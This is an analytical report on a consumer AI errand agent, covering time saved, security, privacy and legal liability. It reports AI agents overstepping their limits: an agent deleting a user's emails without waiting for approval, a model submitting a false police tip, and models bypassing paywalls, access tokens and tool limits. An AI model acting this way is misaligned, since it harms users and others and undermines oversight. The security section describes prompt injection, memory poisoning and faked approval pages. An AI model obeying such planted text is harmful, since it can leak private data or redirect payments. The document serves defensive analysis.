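time by hand − time to explain and check − chance of failure × time to repair

The next table applies this to two invented tasks. Returning the boots takes 30 minutes by hand, or 5 minutes to explain the task to the agent and check the result. If the agent fails, fixing the problem takes 35 minutes. A short email takes 2 minutes to write by hand, or half a minute to check if the agent writes it. If a wrong reply goes out, fixing the problem takes 10 minutes.

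| Minutes saved on average | 50% success | 80% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the boots | 7.5 | 18 | about 23 |
| Answering a short email | −3.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

An agent can fail half the time and still save its owner time on long, tedious jobs, provided the owner notices the failures. On short emails, it has to be very reliable just to avoid losing time. This suggests that phone calls and returns, the hardest features to build, could also be the most valuable, while automatic replies to simple messages may not save enough time to justify checking them.

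The best measured evidence on email comes from a more limited kind of assistant. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, published in 2025, Eleanor Dillon and three colleagues randomly gave half of more than 6,000 office workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises emails, documents and meetings. Over six months, workers with access spent about 80 minutes less on email each week. That average includes people who rarely used the tool, and regular users saved more. Time in meetings didn't change significantly, perhaps because shortening a meeting, unlike changing how you answer email, requires other people's agreement.

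The researchers took these times from software logs instead of asking people to estimate them, so the measured saving should already account for time spent correcting drafts in the mail program. But with Copilot, the worker still decided whether to send each email. Haven could save more time by finishing the whole task, but it could also create work that Copilot didn't, such as finding out what Haven had promised a shop.

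Logs matter because people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because today's tools are much better than those of early 2025. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about any reviewer's or customer's estimate of minutes saved, including any that Hello Haven may collect from its beta users.

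Nobody seems to have published a trial of a personal agent in people with ADHD, though Addante's account of his own ADHD is central to the company's story. The nearest evidence comes from the UK Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot with its own staff, in which neurodivergent employees, a group that includes people with ADHD, dyslexia and autism, were more satisfied with it than their colleagues. Time saved may be the wrong measure for these users. Someone who puts off a ten-minute call until the return period has expired loses the price of the boots, and an agent that makes the call in time saves him that money, however long the call takes. But an agent that sends him six approval requests while he is trying to concentrate on something else adds to the problem it was supposed to solve. A trial for these users would need to count missed deadlines and interruptions as well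 as time.

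## What can go wrong when one agent reads everything and can act?

An agent can do far more harm by taking an action its owner never wanted than by failing at an errand, which wastes some of the owner's time. An outsider may deceive the agent, for instance with an email that redirects a refund. The agent may overstep on its own because a shortcut gets the job done. Or the owner may approve the agent's bad idea without reading the request.

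These causes need different remedies. A filter for deceptive emails doesn't restrain an overeager agent, and approval requests help little if the owner taps "yes" out of habit. No known defence reliably stops deception, so careful designers assume it will sometimes succeed and limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection is text planted in an email, page or message that a model mistakes for instructions from its user. The user's request, the stored notes and the email enter the context window as one text. Developers label which part came from whom and train the model to obey only the user. The model usually follows the labels, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

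Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message is a newsletter from a garden centre, whose marketing team has added a request, in white text on a white background, that AI assistants put the spring sale first. She can't see the request, but the software passes it to the model with the rest of the email. If the model follows it, her summary will list the sale above a message from her son's school.

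A conventional security check would find nothing wrong, because nobody broke into her mailbox and the connector did only what she had authorised. The trick becomes dangerous when the hidden request targets something more valuable. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of an email containing invisible instructions for the model to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. Most online services also send password-reset links by email, so an attacker who controls someone's mailbox can often take over their other accounts.

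Anything else the agent reads or hears can carry an injection, including a web page, a text message or a phone call. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant switch on a boiler and open the shutters in a test home.

### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argued in 2025 that an agent is most at risk of leaking data when it has private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out. An agent that lacks any one of these is much harder to exploit. Haven's advertised functions, together with the browser agent from its App Store page, supply all three:

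| Function | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox sorting | The whole mailbox | Every incoming email | None, if it only files messages |
| Follow-ups | Past emails and contacts | Replies | Email and text messages |
| Orders and returns | Addresses, purchases, payment details | Shop pages and emails | Forms and purchases |
| Phone calls | Whatever the errand requires | The other person's words | Speech |
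| Browser agent | Accounts the user has logged in to | Any web page | Forms, and the web addresses it opens |

Haven's channels share one memory, so text that arrives in an email could influence what the agent says on a call two days later. This could make inbox sorting riskier than it looks by itself. With separate assistants, an attacker who deceived one would not reach the others.

Leaks of this kind have already happened in tests. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending one email, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. Willison (2026) described a test in which a web page got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer.

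Meta's security researchers turned Willison's idea into a design rule in October 2025. Their "Agents Rule of Two" says an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change things. If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions. Haven needs all three to run its errands, as does Meta's own agent, Muse.

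### A false memory lasts longer

An injection usually ends with the task if the agent has no memory, but one stored in memory can affect later tasks. For example, an email might arrive in March, apparently from the woman's plumber, with new bank details. If the software stores them as a fact about the plumber and she texts "Pay the plumber" in June, the agent could send the money to a thief. Nothing in her text would be suspicious, and deleting the March email may not delete the stored details.

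That email is ordinary invoice fraud. It didn't need to contain any instructions to an AI, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would let it through. Labelling each fact with its source helps only if the software also blocks payments to a new account when the only evidence for the change is an email. It could ask the owner to call the plumber on the old number.

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial reasons. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies designed to make assistants remember a firm as a trusted source. Many were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary websites. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many assistants went on to favour those firms.

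Laboratory tests have measured how often this attack succeeds, but under conditions that make it easier than it would be against Haven. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that stored past exchanges from many users in a shared memory. An attacker could only send requests like any other user, and tried to plant records that would mislead the agent when someone else asked a related question. More than 95% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and on most tasks the planted records misled the agent over 70% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory-Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found the attack much less effective when the memory already held many genuine records, as a long-time Haven user's would. Haven also describes its memory as private to each user, which would rule out an attack through a shared memory, but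 strangers can still email that user.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Models have become harder to deceive. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* (Edwards, 2025) describes an early test of Claude as a browser agent. Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. One was an email claiming that the agent had to delete the user's messages for security reasons. New safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with further safeguards, against an attacker that adapted its methods. The company still called that a meaningful risk.

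A harder test, from the security company Gray Swan, gave worse results for the same model. It measured how often at least one attack got through when the attacker had several tries:

| Attempts | Measured success | If every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Some attacks failed however many times the attacker tried, which is why the measured figure for 100 attempts is well below 99%. A persistent attacker still usually succeeded. Anthropic published these results and reported worse ones for OpenAI's and Google's models of the time. Stronger models have since replaced all of them and probably resist attacks better, but Anthropic still warns on the current help page for its browser agent that "the risk is not zero."

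A low rate matters because an agent reads so much. Suppose a user receives 150 messages a day, or about 55,000 a year, and one in 5,000 contains an injection that gets past the spam filter. That share is invented, since nobody has good figures for consumer mailboxes. It gives 11 attacks per user per year:

| Success rate per attack | Chance that a user suffers at least one in a year | Successful attacks a year among 10,000 users |
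|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 5,500 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 110 |

Real attacks would be less evenly spread, because an attacker can open an account, test wordings until one works, and then send that one to everybody. Months might pass without trouble before a single email affected a large share of users in one day.

Published defences also tend to be weaker than their reported results suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer's claim to have blocked every attack in a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a system can stop an attacker who can see what fails and try again.

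### What happened to Muse

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, with an unusually detailed account of its security. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres. The agent works in a closed-off part of that machine and never sees the user's real passwords or access keys. Other models check the agent's inputs and outputs for signs of injection, and everything it does in the outside world passes through a program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

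Problems emerged within weeks. *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Meta responded by strengthening its warnings to users. In October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that sensitive chat logs were open to the public and that reading them took no hacking skill. In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a chain of flaws that could let one malicious web page expose a user's private chats.

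Some of these may not have been prompt injections. An agent also has the weaknesses of ordinary software, and the October problem with logs required no attack. An outsider reported the September flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting faults, so the programme worked in that case. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user and up to $300,000 for other faults. The larger award equals 2% of Hello Haven's funding round.

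OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers, lets users install add-ons written by strangers. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 of these add-ons and found that 341 were malicious. The attackers didn't need to deceive the model, because users installed the malicious add-ons themselves. Connectors carry a similar risk if a company lets outsiders write them without checking their work.

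### Overstepping without an attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and when the context window filled up, the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

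Nobody had attacked her, and the model had interpreted her correctly at the start, but a rule kept only in the conversation can disappear with it. She needed ordinary software to enforce the rule and a stop button that worked from her phone.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a stranger case. In July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description.

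Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. The company thought the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police in early October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

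The instructions covered the obvious dangers but missed an unlikely one. A personal agent's errands are more varied than that test, so its list of forbidden acts will have more gaps. For example, if a shop won't refund boots that are too small, the agent might tick "faulty" on the return form to get the money back. It would be lying to the shop in its owner's name, and the owner might see only the refund.

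Most of the other incidents in the same disclosure involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. In some cases Claude bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token to view. In others it used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They came from tests and internal work, so they don't show how often a customer's errand would go wrong this way. But persistence also makes an agent useful when a shop's website is confusing, and a developer who trains away too much of it will get an agent that gives up at the first error message.

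### What the defences cost

Each of the main defences makes the agent less capable or gives its owner more to do:

| Defence | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the access a task needs | The briefing can read mail but not send it | More set-up, and some errands stop for lack of access |
| Separating the user's instructions from outside text | An email can supply a return number but can't start a payment | The agent can't adapt freely to what it reads |
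| Approval before irreversible acts | The owner confirms a purchase | Interruptions, and no progress while the owner is asleep |
| Spending limits | No more than $50 a day without permission | Some legitimate purchases wait |
| Logs and undo | Deleted emails stay recoverable for 30 days | More stored private data, and someone has to read the log |

Separating instructions from outside text is the most promising protection against prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, CaMeL, that does this with two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The other reads emails and web pages and extracts facts such as a date or an address, but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each fact came from, and blocks forbidden actions, such as sending a private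 document to an address found in a stranger's email.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss for much stronger protection than a filter provides. The loss could be larger for Haven's errands, because they often depend on outsiders' instructions. The man with the boots had to phone because the shop's rules required it, and his agent learned this from the shop's text. A strict system would have stopped at that point and asked him what to do.

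Spending limits are simpler and work even when the model is completely wrong, because the payment software enforces them. They don't protect private information, though. The owner may be able to reverse a payment, but can't take back a medical letter sent to the wrong person. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes would give the owner a chance to cancel one, but it would slow replies.

### When people stop reading the requests

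Approval works only if the owner reads the request. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming tool approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved a long run of requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so many had probably moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That works for a programmer at a screen, but Haven's users would presumably delegate a phone call so they could do something else.

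Older research on browser warnings suggests that how often requests appear matters. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users ignored about 70% of security certificate warnings, which were common and often false alarms, but fewer than a quarter of malware or phishing warnings.

The usual response to approval fatigue is to grant standing permission for low-risk actions and ask the owner only about the ones that matter. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, and one a month is a serious mistake. If the owner has to approve everything, the mistake is one of 1,200 requests that month. If standing permissions cover 36 of the daily actions and the mistake is not among them, it is one of 120 and much easier to notice. Anthropic reported in 2025 that letting Claude Code work without asking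 inside a restricted area of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use.

It is hard to decide what counts as low risk. A harmless-sounding permission like "Reply to people I know" would let a deceived agent send a user's private letters to any acquaintance whose account a criminal had taken over. "Accept meeting times from colleagues, without attachments" is narrower and much safer. But users have to set up more permissions when each one is narrower, which is a burden for anyone and especially for the customers with ADHD whom Addante's story addresses.

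An approval also has to come from the owner. Dina (2026), in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*, reports Dante's claim that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI accepted faked web pages as real permission for tasks they would normally refuse. Dante sells a product for tracking agents and gave no success rates, so the claim is only a warning. A safe design would accept approvals only through the app itself. It would also build the approval request from the action the software is about to take, showing the real recipient and amount, because a deceived model may describe a theft as a routine refund.

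### What Hello Haven has published

Hello Haven has published very little about any of this. Its September announcement lists permissions among the things Haven remembers, but doesn't explain which actions need approval or whether users can set a spending limit. On its App Store page in May, Hello Haven promised that user data is "always encrypted". Encryption protects the data from someone who steals the stored files, but not from prompt injection, because the agent has to read the messages unencrypted to do its job. The page mentioned no security testing, even for the experimental browser agent.

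As of early December 2026, the company had published no attack rates, outside security review or bug bounty. Haven may still have good controls, since small companies often keep such details private or haven't had time to write them up. However, outside evidence is less helpful than usual because Haven uses many models, and resistance to injection varies between them. Software that picks the cheapest adequate model for each step might assign the inbox, where most text from strangers arrives, to one of the models most vulnerable to injection. In that case, the attack rate of Haven's best model wouldn't indicate a user's risk.

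## Who sees the data, and who is responsible for what the agent does?

Haven almost certainly has to pass parts of its users' messages to other companies. Few start-ups run their own data centres or telephone networks, and Hello Haven says it draws on hundreds of models and technologies. Users' privacy therefore depends on Hello Haven's contracts with those companies as well as its own security. Users may also be legally responsible for what the agent does in their name, under laws mostly written before such agents existed.

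### The promises and the privacy label

On its App Store page in May, Hello Haven promised that user data is always encrypted and never sold. Speaking as the app, it added: "I don't share it. I don't train on it." According to the privacy label on the same page, the company may collect location, contact details, user content, identifiers, usage data and sensitive information, and link them to the user's identity.

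The label doesn't by itself contradict the promises, because it covers what a developer collects and the promises are about what happens to the data afterward. Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the device and the developer or a partner can access it for longer than the immediate request requires, so the label means that Hello Haven or its partners may keep users' information. "Sensitive info" is Apple's category for matters such as religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy and political opinions. Developers fill in these labels themselves.

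Hello Haven's May label didn't include Apple's separate heading for data used to track people across other companies' apps and websites, mostly for advertising. It also didn't list purchases, payment details or the user's address book. Those last omissions were plausible for an app that didn't advertise orders or returns, but Haven's newer features would probably need some of this data, so a label that still omitted all of it would give reason to doubt its accuracy.

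The promise about training is unclear because its two versions differ in scope. The first says the data is "never used to train anyone else", which would allow Hello Haven to train a model for the user's own benefit, perhaps to imitate their writing. The later "I don't train on it" rules that out too.

The store page doesn't list outside processors, retention periods or deletion terms. It links to a privacy policy, where a prospective user can look for them. Apple requires apps that offer accounts to let users delete their accounts inside the app, but copies of their data can survive in backups or with suppliers.

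### Where a request goes

When the man texts that his boots are too small, his request probably passes through at least six kinds of company:

| Company | What it handles |
|---|---|
| Hello Haven | His text, the stored order, the agent's actions and the result |
| Hosting firm | The computers and disks that hold Hello Haven's data |
| Telephone and messaging carriers | His text in readable form, and the sound of the call |
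| Model providers | His request, the order confirmation and the clerk's words |
| Mail service | The order confirmation and the shipping label |
| Shop | His name, his order number and whatever the agent tells the clerk |

Ordinary text messages and phone calls are not end-to-end encrypted, so the carriers that deliver them can read or hear them. "Always encrypted" may be true of Hello Haven's storage and of the connection between its app and its servers, but it can't be true of a text's entire route from sender to recipient. Apple doesn't let other companies' apps read an iPhone's text messages or listen to its calls, so Haven's access is probably limited to texts and calls that go through a number it controls.

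"I don't share it" is harder to reconcile with this list. In everyday English, sending someone's email to a model provider is sharing it. California's privacy law defines sharing more narrowly, as giving personal information to another company for advertising based on people's activity across different businesses. Under that law, a company neither sells nor shares data when it sends the data to a supplier whose contract forbids the supplier to use it for its own purposes. Hello Haven probably means something similar, though its store page doesn't define the word.

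Large providers' standard terms make such a promise possible. OpenAI, for example, doesn't by default train on data that business customers send through its programming interface, and it normally deletes that data within 30 days. But Hello Haven would need equally strict terms from every supplier that receives personal data, because it would break its promise if the orchestration layer sent even one email to a cheap model whose provider keeps requests for training.

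Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to say where they send personal data, including to outside AI companies, and to get explicit permission first. A new user should therefore see such a request in Haven, which may be the quickest way to learn which companies receive the data.

Connected apps keep their own copies of users' data. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* make OpenAI and each app that connects to its products separately responsible for the personal data they handle. If Haven's connectors work the same way, deleting an order from Haven's memory would not delete the shop's record of it.

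Employees may also see the data. The *Privacy Policy* of Ohai, a comparable assistant, describes a service provided by AI and "trained internal personnel". Hello Haven's store page mentions no such staff, but someone has to investigate when an errand goes wrong, and that may involve reading the messages.

### Could Hello Haven turn to advertising?

Addante and Chau come from online advertising, and a record of what a person needs this week would be very valuable to advertisers. It is reasonable to ask whether Haven will one day carry advertising, but the founders' careers are not evidence that they plan it. On its store page, Haven promises never to sell data and declares no tracking, which suggests that they do not.

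Breaking those promises would carry legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive privacy claims by companies of almost any size. In 2021 the maker of the period-tracking app Flo settled FTC charges that it had promised to keep health data private and then shared some of it with Facebook, Google and others. The FTC warned in 2024 that a company may break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow new uses of data it already holds.

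Hello Haven could use some kinds of advertising without breaking any of its promises. For example, Haven could accept a commission from a restaurant it recommends without telling the restaurant anything about the user beyond the booking. Users would find this harder to notice than an advertisement on a search page, because someone who asks for a table on Friday may see only one suggestion. The app was free in May, so users couldn't tell from its price how Hello Haven intended to make money.

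Companies also change their minds. When Hugging Face's *Advertisement, Privacy, and Intimacy* (2025) discussed the privacy risks of chatbot advertising, OpenAI had only hinted at putting ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing them a few months later. A written commitment from Hello Haven not to take payment for recommendations would resolve more doubts than a promise not to sell data.

The promise that data is "never sold" may not cover the sale of the whole company, either. When the genetic testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data was among the assets for sale, though the buyer agreed to honour the existing privacy policy. In December 2025 Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, bought Limitless, the maker of a pendant that records its wearer's conversations. Hello Haven's users would need to know whether a buyer could change the terms for memories already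 stored, and whether they could delete everything first.

### People who never signed up

Ana's sister's Haven assistant may store Ana's diet, her address and the month she moved house, although Ana never agreed to this. If the sisters discuss Ana's divorce or a medical test by email, Haven may store that too. Ana doesn't know the record exists, can't correct it and has no account to delete.

The law mostly leaves people alone when they write about each other in letters and diaries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal and household activity, which would normally cover Ana's sister. The exemption doesn't extend to a company that supplies the tools for it, so if the GDPR applies to Hello Haven, Ana could ask the company what data it holds about her and, in many cases, have that data deleted.

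To answer Ana, Hello Haven would have to search many users' private records for every entry about her, and she may appear under different names in several users' memories. Sending her the results could reveal what those users had written in confidence.

California law gives her less protection, because its right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and Hello Haven would have collected Ana's from her sister. Ana's best option is probably to ask her sister to remove it. The company could help by keeping fewer details about people who aren't users and deleting those details after a set time unless they are needed for an errand.

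### What users can demand

California's main privacy law gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data, but it applies only to businesses that meet at least one of three tests: having annual revenue above about $26.6 million; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households; or making at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Hello Haven probably meets none of them yet. Another California law still requires it to post a privacy policy, and the FTC can hold it to what it promises.

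The GDPR applies to American companies of any size that offer services to people in the EU. It gives people rights to see, correct, delete and export their data, and it generally requires a stronger legal basis for handling information about health, religion or sexuality. The App Store page lists English as the app's only language, but that doesn't show whether Hello Haven seeks European customers.

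Google's rules may protect Haven's users more than either law does. An app that reads Gmail through Google's official connection may use the messages only to provide or improve features the user can see. It may not use them for advertising or to train general-purpose AI models. Its staff may not read them except in limited cases, such as when the user agrees or when they need to investigate a security problem. These limits would still apply if Hello Haven later changed its policy.

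Google also requires most apps that store Gmail data on their own servers to pass a yearly security assessment. If Haven does this, an outside assessor has probably examined it, even though Hello Haven has published no security review. The assessment covers ordinary software security, so passing it would be little evidence that Haven resists prompt injection.

### Can a court obtain the record?

Courts can order companies to hand over stored AI conversations. In its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times won an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's objection that it knew of no other court "ordering wholesale production of personal information at this scale". A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, and details that identify users must be removed first. Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. Earlier in the case,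 the court had ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and that order lasted for several months.

The users in that case were bystanders whose conversations were part of an enormous sample. A Haven user's own divorce or dispute with an employer is a more likely threat. The other side's lawyer can ask the user for relevant records the user controls, and an organised, searchable account of several years would be far more useful than a pile of old emails. US law limits what some online services may hand over in response to a civil subpoena, but it is unclear whether that protection covers an AI's memory. It also doesn't excuse users from producing their own records. The police generally need a warrant to read stored messages.

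A conversation with an AI about a legal problem isn't confidential the way a conversation with a lawyer is. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case were not privileged. A short retention period matters more to people who tell their assistant more.

### When the caller is an AI

The main federal law on automated calls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, weeks after fake calls in President Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that voices generated by AI count as artificial. Callers therefore need the prior consent of the person they call in many cases, but the kind of line matters:

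| Whom the agent phones | Does the federal rule require consent? |
|---|---|
| A restaurant on its landline | No, because the rule covers mobile and home lines |
| A plumber on his mobile | Yes, though advertising the number probably counts as consent to a call about a job |
| The user's sister on her mobile | Yes, and giving her sister the number may not amount to consent to calls from an AI |
| A stranger on a mobile | Yes, and there usually isn't any |

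A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. At $500 each, 10,000 such calls would cost $5 million, a third of Hello Haven's funding round.

It isn't clear whether the user or Hello Haven would count as the caller. In 2015 the FCC treated one app as the caller because it automatically texted people in its users' address books, but treated another app's users as the callers because they chose whom to contact. By that reasoning, a user who tells Haven to phone a particular person might be the caller, while Hello Haven would be at greater risk if Haven followed up on its own with people who hadn't replied.

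The 2024 ruling also carries less weight in court than it did. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the Act, so a judge could decide that a live, responsive AI voice isn't "artificial" as Congress meant the word in 1991. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, but it had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. An existing rule requires artificial-voice messages to identify the responsible person or business at the start.

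State disclosure laws are mostly written for businesses that use AI with consumers. Utah requires many businesses to tell customers who clearly ask that they are dealing with AI, and Maine requires disclosure when a business's chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer. California requires automated calls with a prerecorded message to disclose any artificial voice. With Haven, the consumer uses AI to deal with the business, so a shop clerk who asks whether she is talking to a machine may have no right to an answer under these laws. The EU's broader AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious.

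Federal law and most states allow recording a call with one participant's consent, but California and about ten other states generally require everyone's consent. A restaurant booking is less likely than a family conversation to count as confidential, though California's rule for mobile and cordless phones also covers calls that aren't confidential.

An agent that only transcribes the call may not avoid the problem. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California let a lawsuit over Google's call-centre AI continue. The plaintiffs argued that Google was an outsider listening in, and the judge found that Google's ability to use the calls for its own purposes was enough to support that claim at that stage. A model provider that processes Haven's calls could face the same argument.

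Haven could avoid much of this risk by having the agent open each call with a sentence such as "I'm an AI assistant calling for David Hill, and I'm recording this call." Some clerks would hang up, so fewer calls would succeed, but the disclosure is fairer to them. The agent would still need consent before phoning a private person's mobile.

### Who pays for the wrong boots?

If the man asks for size 10 and his agent orders size 11, he probably has a binding contract with the shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did, and one can also form a contract with a person. A federal law has much the same effect, provided that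 the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

UETA's official commentary treats the program as a tool and generally holds whoever uses it responsible for the result. The commentary was written for much simpler software, which followed fixed rules. But a shop that receives an ordinary order can't know that the customer wanted another size, so it makes sense for the loss to fall on the customer first.

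The law on human agents usually leads to the same result. An employer is bound by what an assistant does with the employer's permission, which is called actual authority. The employer may also be bound by apparent authority, when the employer's own conduct leads a shop to reasonably believe the assistant has permission. Software can't strictly be an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person, but courts may apply similar reasoning. A man who gives Haven his card and shop password has made it look authorised to buy boots, though he has a better argument that he isn't bound if it buys 400 pairs.

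UETA also lets an individual cancel some mistaken orders if the shop's system gave no chance to correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, follow the shop's instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule is written for mistakes, such as typing 11 instead of 10, that a person makes while dealing with someone else's program. It is unclear whether it also applies when the person's own program makes the mistake.

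Who bears the loss also depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|
| The agent ordered the wrong size | The user, unless the shop accepts returns |
| The shop sent a different size from the one ordered | The shop |
| A thief used a stolen credit card number | Mostly the card issuer or the shop, since federal law caps the user's liability at $50 |
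| A hidden instruction made the agent buy something | Unclear, because the user did authorise the agent to use the card |

A card dispute wouldn't normally help in the first case, because the shop delivered what was ordered. In the last case, the user and the bank would argue over whether permission to use a card covers a purchase made by a deceived agent. A record of the exact instruction would help settle that dispute. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, creates signed "mandates" that record what the user authorised, so a shop or bank can check them later.

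The user could then try to recover the money from Hello Haven, but the outcome would depend heavily on the company's terms. Terms for comparable products tend to protect the provider. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic warned that actions taken by its software might contain errors and told users to check them. OpenAI's terms limited its liability to $100 or whatever the customer had paid in the previous year, whichever was more. A cap like that would cover an $89 pair of boots but not a non-refundable flight. Courts don't enforce every such clause, but few people would sue over a pair of boots. A start-up that wanted customers to trust it with errands could promise to refund purchases that went against a clear instruction, which would cost little if such mistakes were rare.

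### Can a user's permission get an agent into Amazon?

A customer may want an agent to shop on a website whose owner forbids it. The leading American dispute over this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can search for and buy products in the user's Amazon account. In October 2025, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter accusing it of "subterfuge" and citing reports that Comet had followed a link in an obvious phishing email and asked the user for bank details. Amazon sued in November. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping and for refusing to stop.

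Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) concluded that an agent might break the law if the website prohibited its access, even if the user had given permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold within days.

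On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, because the users had. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

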